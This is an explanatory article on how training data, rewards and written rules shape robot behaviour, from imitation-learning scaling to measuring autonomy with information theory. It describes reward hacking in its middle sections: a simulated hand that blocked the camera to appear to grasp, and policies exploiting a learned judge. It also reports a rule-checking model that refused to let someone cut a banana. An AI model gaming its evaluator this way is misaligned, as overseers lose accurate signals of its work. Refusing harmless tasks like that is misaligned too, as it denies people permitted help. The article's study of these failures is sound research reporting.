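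Disturbances and delays can vary too. The simulated humanoids in *HANDOFF* (2026) received a random push every one to three seconds, which changed their speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction. They also stayed upright when the pushes were four times as strong. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds between observation and action, so that their model would produce smooth movement even when its computer was slow.

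### More rooms or more recordings?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a team from Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai tested which kind of variety helps. The models are now old, but few experiments since have varied the data so systematically. The team recorded 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse each time it changed places. It then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these pairs of place and object, with different fractions of the recordings.

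The team tested each policy in eight new places, with two new objects and five trials in each place. Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task, and the team rescaled the total so that a perfect run scored 1. To limit bias, the computer randomly chose the policy for each trial.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law, 1 − score = β*X*^α, where *X* is the number of pairs and α is negative. Each doubling of the number of pairs therefore cut the shortfall by about the same proportion. Recording more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The team then recorded 50 demonstrations for each of 32 pairs on two further tasks, which took four people one afternoon.

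| Task | Success rate in new places | Standard deviation between places |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Positioning a mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

With five trials in each place, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 to 16 points between places, so the spread in the table gives little reason to think that some rooms were much harder than others. The power law is less certain than the success rates because each curve is fitted to six data points. For the mouse task, it predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, which the team did not test.

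Data other than the demonstrations also mattered. The policies used an image model called DINOv2, which other researchers had already trained on a large collection of pictures. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with this model, but only 0.03 when the team trained a network of the same design from scratch. Whoever assembled those pictures therefore influenced how the robot pours water, presumably without having that task in mind.

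### When the robot learns the wrong cue

Each policy in that experiment had only one task. A generalist robot policy is one large trained model that controls a robot across many tasks, usually from camera images and a written or spoken instruction. It has to learn which parts of its input determine the right action, and the training data may make irrelevant parts look informative.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. In simulation, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently reached for a can of Coke. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different parts of the collection, and the policies seem to have relied more on what the scene looked like than on the instruction.

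The same effect appeared on a real arm running π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. In the demonstrations used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), the camera was in position A for one instruction and position B for another. When the robot was later given the second instruction with the camera in position A, it often carried out the first. Camera position had been enough to tell the tasks apart in training, so the policy could fit its data without using the instructions.

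For two sets of recordings that share no camera positions or instructions, Xing and colleagues measure how much the camera position reveals about the instruction as 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the sum of the variety of positions and instructions within each set, in bits. If each set has one position and one instruction, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, meaning the camera position fully determines the instruction. If each set has four positions and four instructions, with every pairing equally common, *C* is 8 and the measure drops to a third.

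Two changes to the data reduced the problem. The table shows the success rate on combinations of camera and instruction that were absent from the data. It also shows a shortcut score, which is a human rating of how much the robot followed the camera instead of the instruction.

| Data for fine-tuning π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both camera positions | 0 | 75% |
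| With artificial images of each scene from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the robot did not have to handle it in the test. Seeing the same task from both positions made the camera position a less reliable cue. Adding variety can hurt, however, if each task has its own viewpoint. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten in this way in a simulated experiment, success on new combinations fell to zero.

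This result qualifies the advice to collect data in as many places as possible. The Tsinghua-led team used a different object in each place, so place and object were perfectly correlated. This did no harm because the robot had to do the same thing everywhere. If it had been trained to pour from the bottle in the kitchen and throw away the bottle in the office, it might have learned to choose between the two actions based on the room's appearance.

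Xing and colleagues showed that shortcuts exist but did not identify which ones policies learn from the full million-episode collection. They note that the developers of π0.5 (another Physical Intelligence model) and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics largely avoided that collection and instead built datasets that held some factors fixed and systematically varied others.

### Generalist robot policies in 2026

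Physical Intelligence released the robot model π0.7 in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters and builds on Gemma 3, an open Google model that could already process images and text. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company considers the training recipe more important than the architecture.

That recipe uses much more than good demonstrations. Ai and colleagues trained on data from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, videos of people doing tasks, and pictures and text from the web. They also included failed attempts, runs by earlier models, and recordings of people stepping in when a robot went wrong. Those recordings are similar to DAgger's labels because they show what a person does in a situation that the robot's own actions led to.

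Imitating failures would normally teach a robot to fail. To prevent this, people rated the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained mistakes. The model received these labels and the episode's length as part of its input. When the robot works, its input always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration among the shortest 15% in the data for that task. Versions trained without the labels or without the earlier models' runs did worse on all the tasks in that comparison, mostly because they completed fewer tasks per hour. The raters' idea of a good performance therefore helps shape the robot's behaviour, even in tasks they never demonstrated.

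The team tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed them considerably better than the company's two previous models. In another test, the robot had to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in a tub for dirty tableware, the reverse of what robots had always done in the training data. The new model again did much better than its predecessors, which suggests that it relies less on the kind of shortcut that Xing and colleagues found in π0.

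Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes telling a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After a long search of the data they had assembled, the developers found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some related recordings in a public dataset. They suspect that web data contributed too, but they could not say exactly where the behaviour came from.

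The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes Shi, a researcher on the project, as saying that an early air fryer experiment had a 5% success rate. After about half an hour of work on how to explain the task to the model, the rate was 95%. The learned skills were the same in both cases, so a generalist policy's success rate means little without the instruction used.

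The clearest example of behaviour that nobody demonstrated comes from folding laundry. The company had recorded people folding T-shirts with a pair of small robot arms, and then ran the model on a pair of much larger, heavier industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The larger arms had to move quite differently, but they folded shirts about as reliably as human operators who had an average of 375 hours of practice at controlling robots remotely and were trying those arms for the first time.

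These are the developer's own tests. The team kept runs from its generalisation tests out of the training data, so the model had not been trained on them. But the team concedes that, with so much data, it is hard to say how new an instruction is.

Google DeepMind has published less detail about its latest models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how the first version started from the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 and added training on robot actions and on reasoning about physical scenes. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new version can control an entire humanoid, including its legs. A smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The announcement gives no success rates.

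In *Whole-Body UMI* (2026), people recorded 200 demonstrations per task in about 90 minutes with a hand-held gripper. The humanoid's whole-body movements came from separate motion-capture data. With this data, the robot moved a bottle from a low shelf to a high one in 8 of 10 trials but tossed a ball into a basket in only 3 of 10. Small errors matter more in the toss because the robot cannot correct the ball's path after letting go.

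Even a capable learned policy may not always react to new camera images. In *CLIFT* (2026), a project that fine-tunes DeepMind's on-device model for a humanoid, the policy uses the latest images to compute 1.6 seconds of movement at once, and computes the next stretch only after the robot has finished. In the meantime, the arms follow the computed movements much as they would follow a script, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced.

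*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares general-purpose language models from different developers that direct a robot through an interface, so it doesn't independently test π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2. In its case studies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disposed of rubbish, fetched a cup from a cabinet, and opened a door and went through it. Extra guidance on handling objects changed how the model grasped them and made it more successful. This fits the air fryer result, where the wording of the instructions also made up for missing demonstrations.

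### Where does "before runtime" end?

Perseverance's engineers keep sending it new software, so it made sense to treat each drive as a separate runtime. The same convention works for a learned policy that stays fixed between updates. Everything the robot learned before the latest update then counts as specified, including what it learned from its own earlier runs.

People can change a robot's behaviour substantially in this way without recording new demonstrations. Suppose the courtyard robot goes round the crate 100 times following its learned odds, 70 times north over the gravel and 30 times over the grass. Its owners discard half of the gravel runs because the wheels slipped, then retrain the policy on the remaining 65 runs. The probability of going north drops from 70% to 54%. If they repeat the process, it drops to 37%, and the robot now usually crosses the grass, although most of the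 original drivers took the gravel. The change came from the owners' rule for discarding runs.

In the air fryer experiment, instructions given at runtime later became training data. A person first acted as an operator, talking the robot through the task. Physical Intelligence then used those instructions to fine-tune a second policy that produces the steps itself, after which the robot did the task much better without a coach. A person who takes over from a failing robot is also both an operator and a source of training data if the recording goes into the next training set.

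More people will probably shape robots' behavior through training data. On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a beta service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots over the internet. A customer who uploads recordings helps design the robot's behavior, but may know very little about the data the model was already trained on. If the robot misbehaves, the cause could be the customer's recordings, the company's, or a correlation that appears only when the two are combined.

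A robot can also adapt while running without learning anything permanent. The π0.7 model receives up to six earlier camera frames, one second apart, so its second attempt at a drawer can differ from its first. Its parameters don't change, and the effect ends once those frames are too old to be included. This is consistent with the definition because it resembles a planner responding to a newly detected crate.

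A robot's behavior is harder to trace to choices made beforehand when the robot learns while it works. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence presented a method for online reinforcement learning, in which a robot's policy changes as the robot gathers experience and receives a numerical score for how well it did. The designers fix the starting policy, the score, and the rule for updating the policy, but the policy the robot has after a month of work also depends on what happens to it during that month. Two robots that were identical when they started work in different kitchens could therefore later behave differently in the same room.

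## How do objectives and written rules shape what a robot does?

Designers can also train a robot without demonstrating the task. In reinforcement learning, they define what counts as a good result by writing a reward function, which scores each step the robot takes. A computer then searches for the policy that earns the highest total score.

Let *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) be the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ and reaching situation *s*ₜ₊₁. The goal of training is to find a policy π that maximises the expected total reward, *J*(π) = E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)]. The sum covers every step of one attempt, and the expectation averages over whatever varies between attempts, such as the starting position. A new policy typically acts almost at random. The computer runs it many times, often in simulation, and adjusts it so that actions followed by high totals become more likely.

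### A delivery robot that learns to collide

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every step and 5 for every collision. It can take a clear route of 12 steps, or a short route of 5 steps on which it hits a trolley. The clear route scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the short route scores 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, so the robot learns to take the short route and hit the trolley.

If the designer changes the collision penalty to *c*, the short route scores 5 − *c*, which is better than the detour's −2 whenever *c* is below 7. The arrival reward doesn't affect the choice of route, because the robot earns it either way. The threshold is 7 because the short route saves seven steps at 1 point each. In a bigger building where the detour takes 30 extra steps, the robot would collide at any penalty below 30. A designer who settled on a penalty of 8 after tests in the first building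 would have seen no collisions there, but the robot would collide in the bigger building.

A higher penalty can also stop the deliveries if the robot is allowed to stay in its dock, which scores 0. With a penalty of 8, the short route scores −3 and the clear route still scores −2, so the best policy is never to leave the dock. Raising the arrival reward to 20 solves this, because the clear route then scores 8, the short route 7 and the dock still 0.

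Whether the collision counts as non-deterministic autonomy depends on when the optimising happens. If training ends before the first delivery, the collision is already part of the policy, and by the convention for trained behaviour it counts as specified by people before runtime, even though nobody wanted it. If the designers instead give the same scores to a planner, the robot works out at runtime that hitting the trolley scores higher. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system of the second kind, Language to Rewards, in which a language model sets the parameters of a reward function and a controller optimises the robot's actions for that reward in real time.

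### Cars that would rather crash than stay parked

The delivery robot's problem is common in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Nine of the ten had enough detail to score two imaginary cases, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

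Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. For the delivery robot, suppose the collision penalty is 50 and the trolley is only sometimes in the way. The short route scores 5 without a collision and −45 with one. On average, it therefore scores better than staying in the dock as long as the robot collides on fewer than one in ten trips, even though the penalty looks severe.

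None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for such a driver and still score as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less. All of them are several years old and come from research papers, so we can't use them to judge the software in cars on the road today.

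Such numbers remain in use partly because of how researchers choose rewards. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. A reward function tuned this way can end up working only with a particular learning algorithm, length of training and set of roads, much as a penalty of 8 works in one building.

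A weak crash penalty may help early in training, when a car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty could teach it to stand still and learn nothing more. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final policy has to satisfy the reward the designers intended.

### When the judge sees only a picture

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained agents on those preferences without access to the task's reward function. Simulated robots learned to move from these comparisons, which covered less than 1% of what the agents did.

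This line of work also produced a well-known failure, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people watched on a screen and judged whether it was holding it. They saw the scene from only one angle, so they in effect rewarded the robot for appearing to grasp the object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object without touching it.

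Models now do much of the judging, but cameras are still a weak point. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a model that looks at eight frames of a robot's attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. The team trained some copies of one policy on Robometer's scores and others on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. It then tested the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

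| Source of the reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's scores made the robot better at the task but almost tripled the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed that increase. The 14-point gap in the wrong-drawer rate between the second and third rows is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, but the same pattern appeared in simulation over many more attempts, and with a second reward model.

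Robometer also did well in the usual check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Both outcomes rose because of how training redistributes probability. Luo and colleagues analyse training that penalises moving too far from the starting policy. Under that penalty, the best new policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to *p* exp(*r*/β), where *p* is its old probability, *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot opens the right drawer in 17% of attempts, the wrong one in 14% and neither in 69%, with invented rewards of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the shares become 34%, 25% and 41%. The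 wrong drawer's share grows, even though its reward is lower than the right drawer's, because it takes probability from the many attempts that opened neither and earned only 0.2.

Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before any training, which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong one. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked, but did not rise in the other two. To fix the problem, they redraw the images with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, so the robot gains nothing by opening the wrong drawer. This worked in their tests, but it requires a way to redraw the scene, which is far easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

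Luck can also affect whether training finds a flaw in a reward function. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), researchers planted a region in a simulation where a robot could tamper with its reward. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal the flaw, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it when the robot's assigned target lay inside the region. A test run without tampering is therefore weak evidence that a reward function has no such flaw. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), the question of how far a robot can be trained on a learned judge's scores before they stop tracking the task is largely undeveloped.

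### Adding hints without changing the goal

A robot that gets points only on arrival may wander for a long time before it earns any, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can easily go wrong. If the delivery robot gets 3 extra points for each step towards its destination and loses nothing extra for stepping back, one step forward and one step back earn it 3 − 2 = 1 point, and it can repeat this for ever without delivering anything.

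Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is *F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). The factor γ, at most 1, is the discount applied to rewards one step later. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about how that environment works.

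When γ is 1, the proof is short because the potentials of all the intermediate situations cancel over a whole trip, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). Let Φ be minus the number of steps left on the shortest route. Φ starts at −5 and ends at 0, so the robot gains 5 points on either route. The clear route now scores 3 and the short route 5. Stepping forward and back no longer earns the robot extra points, because it loses on the second step what it gained on the first.

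However, the short route still scores 2 points more, so the robot still hits the trolley. With this kind of shaping, the hints don't change which behaviour the designer's reward function favours. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can't fix a flawed reward function. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of how good each action is.

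Researchers do not always use the safe form of shaping. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers clearly contained shaping, such as rewards for staying near the middle of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. They had examined eight of these 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". This choice matters for non-deterministic autonomy because every reward for a particular way of driving leaves less for training to discover.

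### Reading a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers make mistakes. The robot therefore treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. The probability that a designer writes a particular reward function is assumed to be proportional to exp(β*V*), where *V* is how good the resulting behaviour would be, by the designer's true standards, in the environment where they planned to use the robot. A high β means the designer rarely makes mistakes. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true reward function from the written one.

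Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wrote the penalty of 5 for a building with nothing to bump into. The robot would have behaved the same there with a penalty of 50, so the written 5 is no evidence about whether the true penalty is 5 or 50. In a new building with a trolley on the short route, that route is worth 0 if the true penalty is 5 and −45 if it is 50, while the clear route is worth −2 in both cases. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the clear route.

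Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world. The designer's reward function covered dirt, grass and a target, but the robot then had to cross maps on which 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that followed the reward function literally often drove through the lava. Robots using the new method mostly avoided it, even when they had no ready-made lava detector and worked from raw sensor-like data. Both kinds of robot did worse when software had first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the software sometimes classified lava as the target. The new method did worse because it had to find a weighted sum of the raw data that explained behaviour planned on the classified map, which is a harder inference.

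The team acknowledges that a cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava. A delivery robot that had never encountered a curtain might take a longer route to avoid brushing against one. The method also has to solve many planning problems to make its inference, and it needs the true reward to be among the possibilities it considers. Those are serious obstacles outside a grid world. The team expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key, which would involve the designer again after the reward function was finished.

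### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka then trained a policy on each one, kept the best, and gave GPT-4 a report on how each component of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revisions. With five rounds per search and five searches, the system could try 400 reward functions for a single task.

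Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks with simulated robots, from drones to five-fingered hands. In their more detailed results, it matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in another. That makes 24 of 29, so the 83% seems to include ties. Eureka also had an advantage because it selected its candidates using the same score as the comparison. But the team kept training settings that other people had tuned for the human-written rewards.

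People supplied that score, which is the main limit of the method. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka cannot define good performance on its own. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the score with a person's written comments on how a humanoid ran. The resulting humanoid ran somewhat slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the version trained for the original score.

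Good results in simulation may also fail to carry over to real robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a reward Eureka found in simulation alone produced a policy that left a real four-legged robot unable to walk, with a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a successor, DrEureka, which also automates the choice of which physical conditions to vary in simulation.

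Many other successors have changed the search. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, explores a branching tree of reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods with equal amounts of policy training and found surprisingly small differences between most of them. Of 30 design choices it tested separately, only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing components, as a designer does when changing a collision penalty from 5 to 8. Researchers still use Eureka's original loop as a baseline, and *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran it with GPT-6 Astra in place of GPT-4.

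High scores in that comparison did not always mean good behaviour. One policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Only two people did the rating, both members of the team, but scripts the team wrote to make the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place also earned similar scores. The reward therefore allows far more kinds of behaviour than its designers can have intended.

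### Rules in plain language

Designers can now write some rules in ordinary sentences. A language model that directs a robot can read a list of rules together with each instruction and check whether the instruction breaks them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list a constitution. The team at Google DeepMind generated most of its constitutions automatically and built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare them.

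The process started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices taken by robots and people. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it to the photograph. The model then generated contexts for the scene, desirable and undesirable instructions for each context, and rules against the undesirable instructions. One rule generated from the chainsaw image was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

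The team's best method for combining thousands of such rules was to go through them one at a time, adding a rule only if it was new and caused no ethical conflict with the others. In a further step, called auto-amending, a model described a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, then amended the rule. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

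The benchmark has three parts. One uses pictures like those above, another uses scenarios based on American hospital injury records, and the third contains moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's verdict on an instruction agreed with human judgements. In a second version of the test, the team told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model.

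| Constitution | Characters | Normal test | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
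| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is an average of the two tests. The gain over having no constitution is 26 points on that average, but only about 4 points on the normal test. The comparison is also uneven because, without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than judging whether it breaks a rule. The team compared 339 constitutions, so the best one's score is probably due in part to luck. Amending a constitution did not always improve it, and ten rounds of amendments made Asimov's laws perform worse on both tests.

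A separate test used seven driving situations in which earlier researchers had tricked a language model into giving a robot car dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian. A second model with a suitable constitution caught all seven. A second model without a constitution also caught all seven when its prompt told it to reason step by step and warned it about such tricks. With only seven cases, this result supports, at most, having a second model check the first.

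These scores measure verdicts on instructions, so a robot could pass and still knock over a glass because its arm moved badly. The verdicts can also be odd. In a live video demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana because it considered the banana fragile. No rule mentioned bananas, and the model had applied a general rule about fragile things to a case that the rule's writers presumably never considered.

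General rules leave more of these decisions to the model at runtime, and the test with reversed values gives a rough idea of how many. The two-line constitution about a good person did best on the normal test, but its score fell by 27.5 points when the model's idea of good was reversed, compared with 6.8 points for the 128 detailed rules. A rule against leaving a fenced area works even if the model has bad values, because applying it doesn't require judging what is good. The gap probably understates how much the short constitution depends on the model, since the reversal was incomplete. Without a constitution, a full reversal would have lowered the score from 83.6% to 16.4%, but the actual score was twice that.

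## How could one measure what was left open?

Kim and colleagues suggest three rough ways to measure non-deterministic autonomy: the number of "if" statements in a robot's code, the diversity of the environments it might run in, and the sophistication of the processes that select its actions. They object that in all three cases the robot's programming would still determine its actions in a given context. Each measure also has its own problems.

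Counting "if" statements tends to rank robots in the wrong order. A programmer could make a robot take different routes in different buildings by writing one "if" for each building, with each "if" settling another case in advance. A planner handles all the buildings with the same code, so the robot whose designer left less open would have the higher count. The count also depends on programming style, because a lookup table can replace a long chain of "if" statements without changing what the robot does. The count is nearly useless for a neural network, because the code multiplies and adds numbers in the same way before and after training.

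The diversity of environments is more a property of the world than of the robot. The courtyard script would do the same thing in any courtyard, so diversity matters only if the robot responds to it.

The sophistication of a robot's software is a poor measure of how much people left open. Sophistication has no obvious unit, and sophisticated software may only carry out a route that people chose, as on Perseverance's unguarded drives. A coin flip is about the simplest way to select an action, but nobody decides its result beforehand.

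Kim and colleagues' objection is correct for any deterministic program, but it applies equally to the script and the planner. The two robots differ in how much their movements depend on the context. Information theory can measure that dependence, although the example below is an illustration, not an established scale for robots.

### Four junctions and sixteen layouts

Suppose a robot drives through four junctions and turns left or right at each, giving it 2⁴ = 16 possible routes. Movable walls put the building into one of 16 equally likely layouts, and each layout has a different correct route. The robot receives a map of the day's layout before it leaves and always makes four turns, even after a mistake.

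The entropy of the robot's actions, *H*(*A*), is an observer's uncertainty about the route before the trip. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of route *a*, then *H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*). The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip. As long as the program stays fixed from trip to trip, the entropy splits exactly into two amounts:

*H*(*A*) = *I*(*A*; *E*) + *H*(*A* | *E*)

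Here *E* is the environment, in this case the layout. The conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *E*) is the uncertainty about the robot's turns that remains when the observer knows the layout. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *E*) is the amount by which knowing the layout reduces uncertainty about the turns. It is also how much someone who saw only the turns would learn about the layout.

| Robot | Entropy of actions (bits) | Information about the layout (bits) | Leftover entropy (bits) | Trips on the correct route |
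|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Planner | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Coin flips | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6% |
| Policy that is right 90% of the time at each junction | 4 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 66% |

The script always takes the same route, so its choice of route has an entropy of 0 bits. The planner and the robot that flips coins each take all 16 routes equally often, so both have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The layout explains all of the planner's entropy and none of the coin-flipping robot's.

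The last robot is in between. At each junction, the leftover entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, or 1.88 bits over four junctions. The other 2.12 bits are information about the layout.

If a program determines the robot's actions in a given context, the leftover entropy is zero, as it is for both the script and the planner. But their actions carry different amounts of information about the layout, which is the difference that matters for the two navigating robots in the taxonomy.

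Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd used mutual information in a similar way for control systems in a 2004 paper, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. They compared how well controllers reduce entropy with and without sensing their surroundings, and expressed the difference in terms of the mutual information between controller and environment.

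The score measures how strictly the robot's turns depend on the layout, not how well it drives. A robot that made the wrong turn at every junction would have the same 4 bits of information about the layout as the planner.

The score also depends on the building. If one layout occurs on 90% of days and the other 15 share the rest equally, the planner's entropy drops from 4 bits to 0.86, even though its code is the same. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) makes the more general point that information measures depend on the environments an agent is tested in, so they are not intrinsic properties of the agent.

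To estimate the two amounts from observed trips, an experimenter has to run each layout many times. With only one run per layout, the layout seems to explain every turn, and even the coin flips appear to have no leftover entropy. Repeating the runs is easy with 16 layouts but impractical with the million or so that 20 junctions would produce.

### Why the same layout can lead to different routes

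Designers of trained robots often introduce leftover entropy deliberately by having the robot draw its action from the policy's probabilities. The courtyard policy that learned to go north with probability 0.7 has a leftover entropy of 0.88 bits if the robot draws its route this way, and zero if it always takes the more likely route.

Rounding can have a similar effect unintentionally. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a large neural network needs an enormous number of additions, and a chip that does many of them in parallel may not combine the results in the same order each time. The differences are tiny and matter only when two actions are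 almost tied. But if the robot then turns left instead of right, its cameras record a different corridor, and all its later actions can change.

Timing can matter too. If a camera image arrives a few milliseconds late, the policy may have to work from the previous one.

How much of this counts as leftover entropy depends on what the observer includes in the environment, *E*. If a formula generates the robot's coin flips and *E* includes the formula's starting value, the robot scores 4 = 4 + 0, the same as the planner. A large information term is therefore evidence of a useful response to the surroundings only if *E* is limited to things that matter for the task.

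A robot that learns between trips might take one route through a layout in March and another in May because its policy has changed, and the formula would count that change as leftover entropy. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, when they measured agents during reinforcement learning. They stopped the training at various points and analysed the policy at each one.

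### A table that drives like a planner

A programmer could also work out the correct route for each of the 16 layouts by hand and store them all in a table. The robot would look up the day's layout and follow the listed route. It would take the same route as the planner on every trip, so it would also score 4 = 4 + 0, even though programmers chose all of the table's routes before runtime and none of the planner's.

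No number of extra trips would reveal this difference. Albantakis notes that two agents with identical input-output behaviour necessarily have the same mutual information between their sensors and motors.

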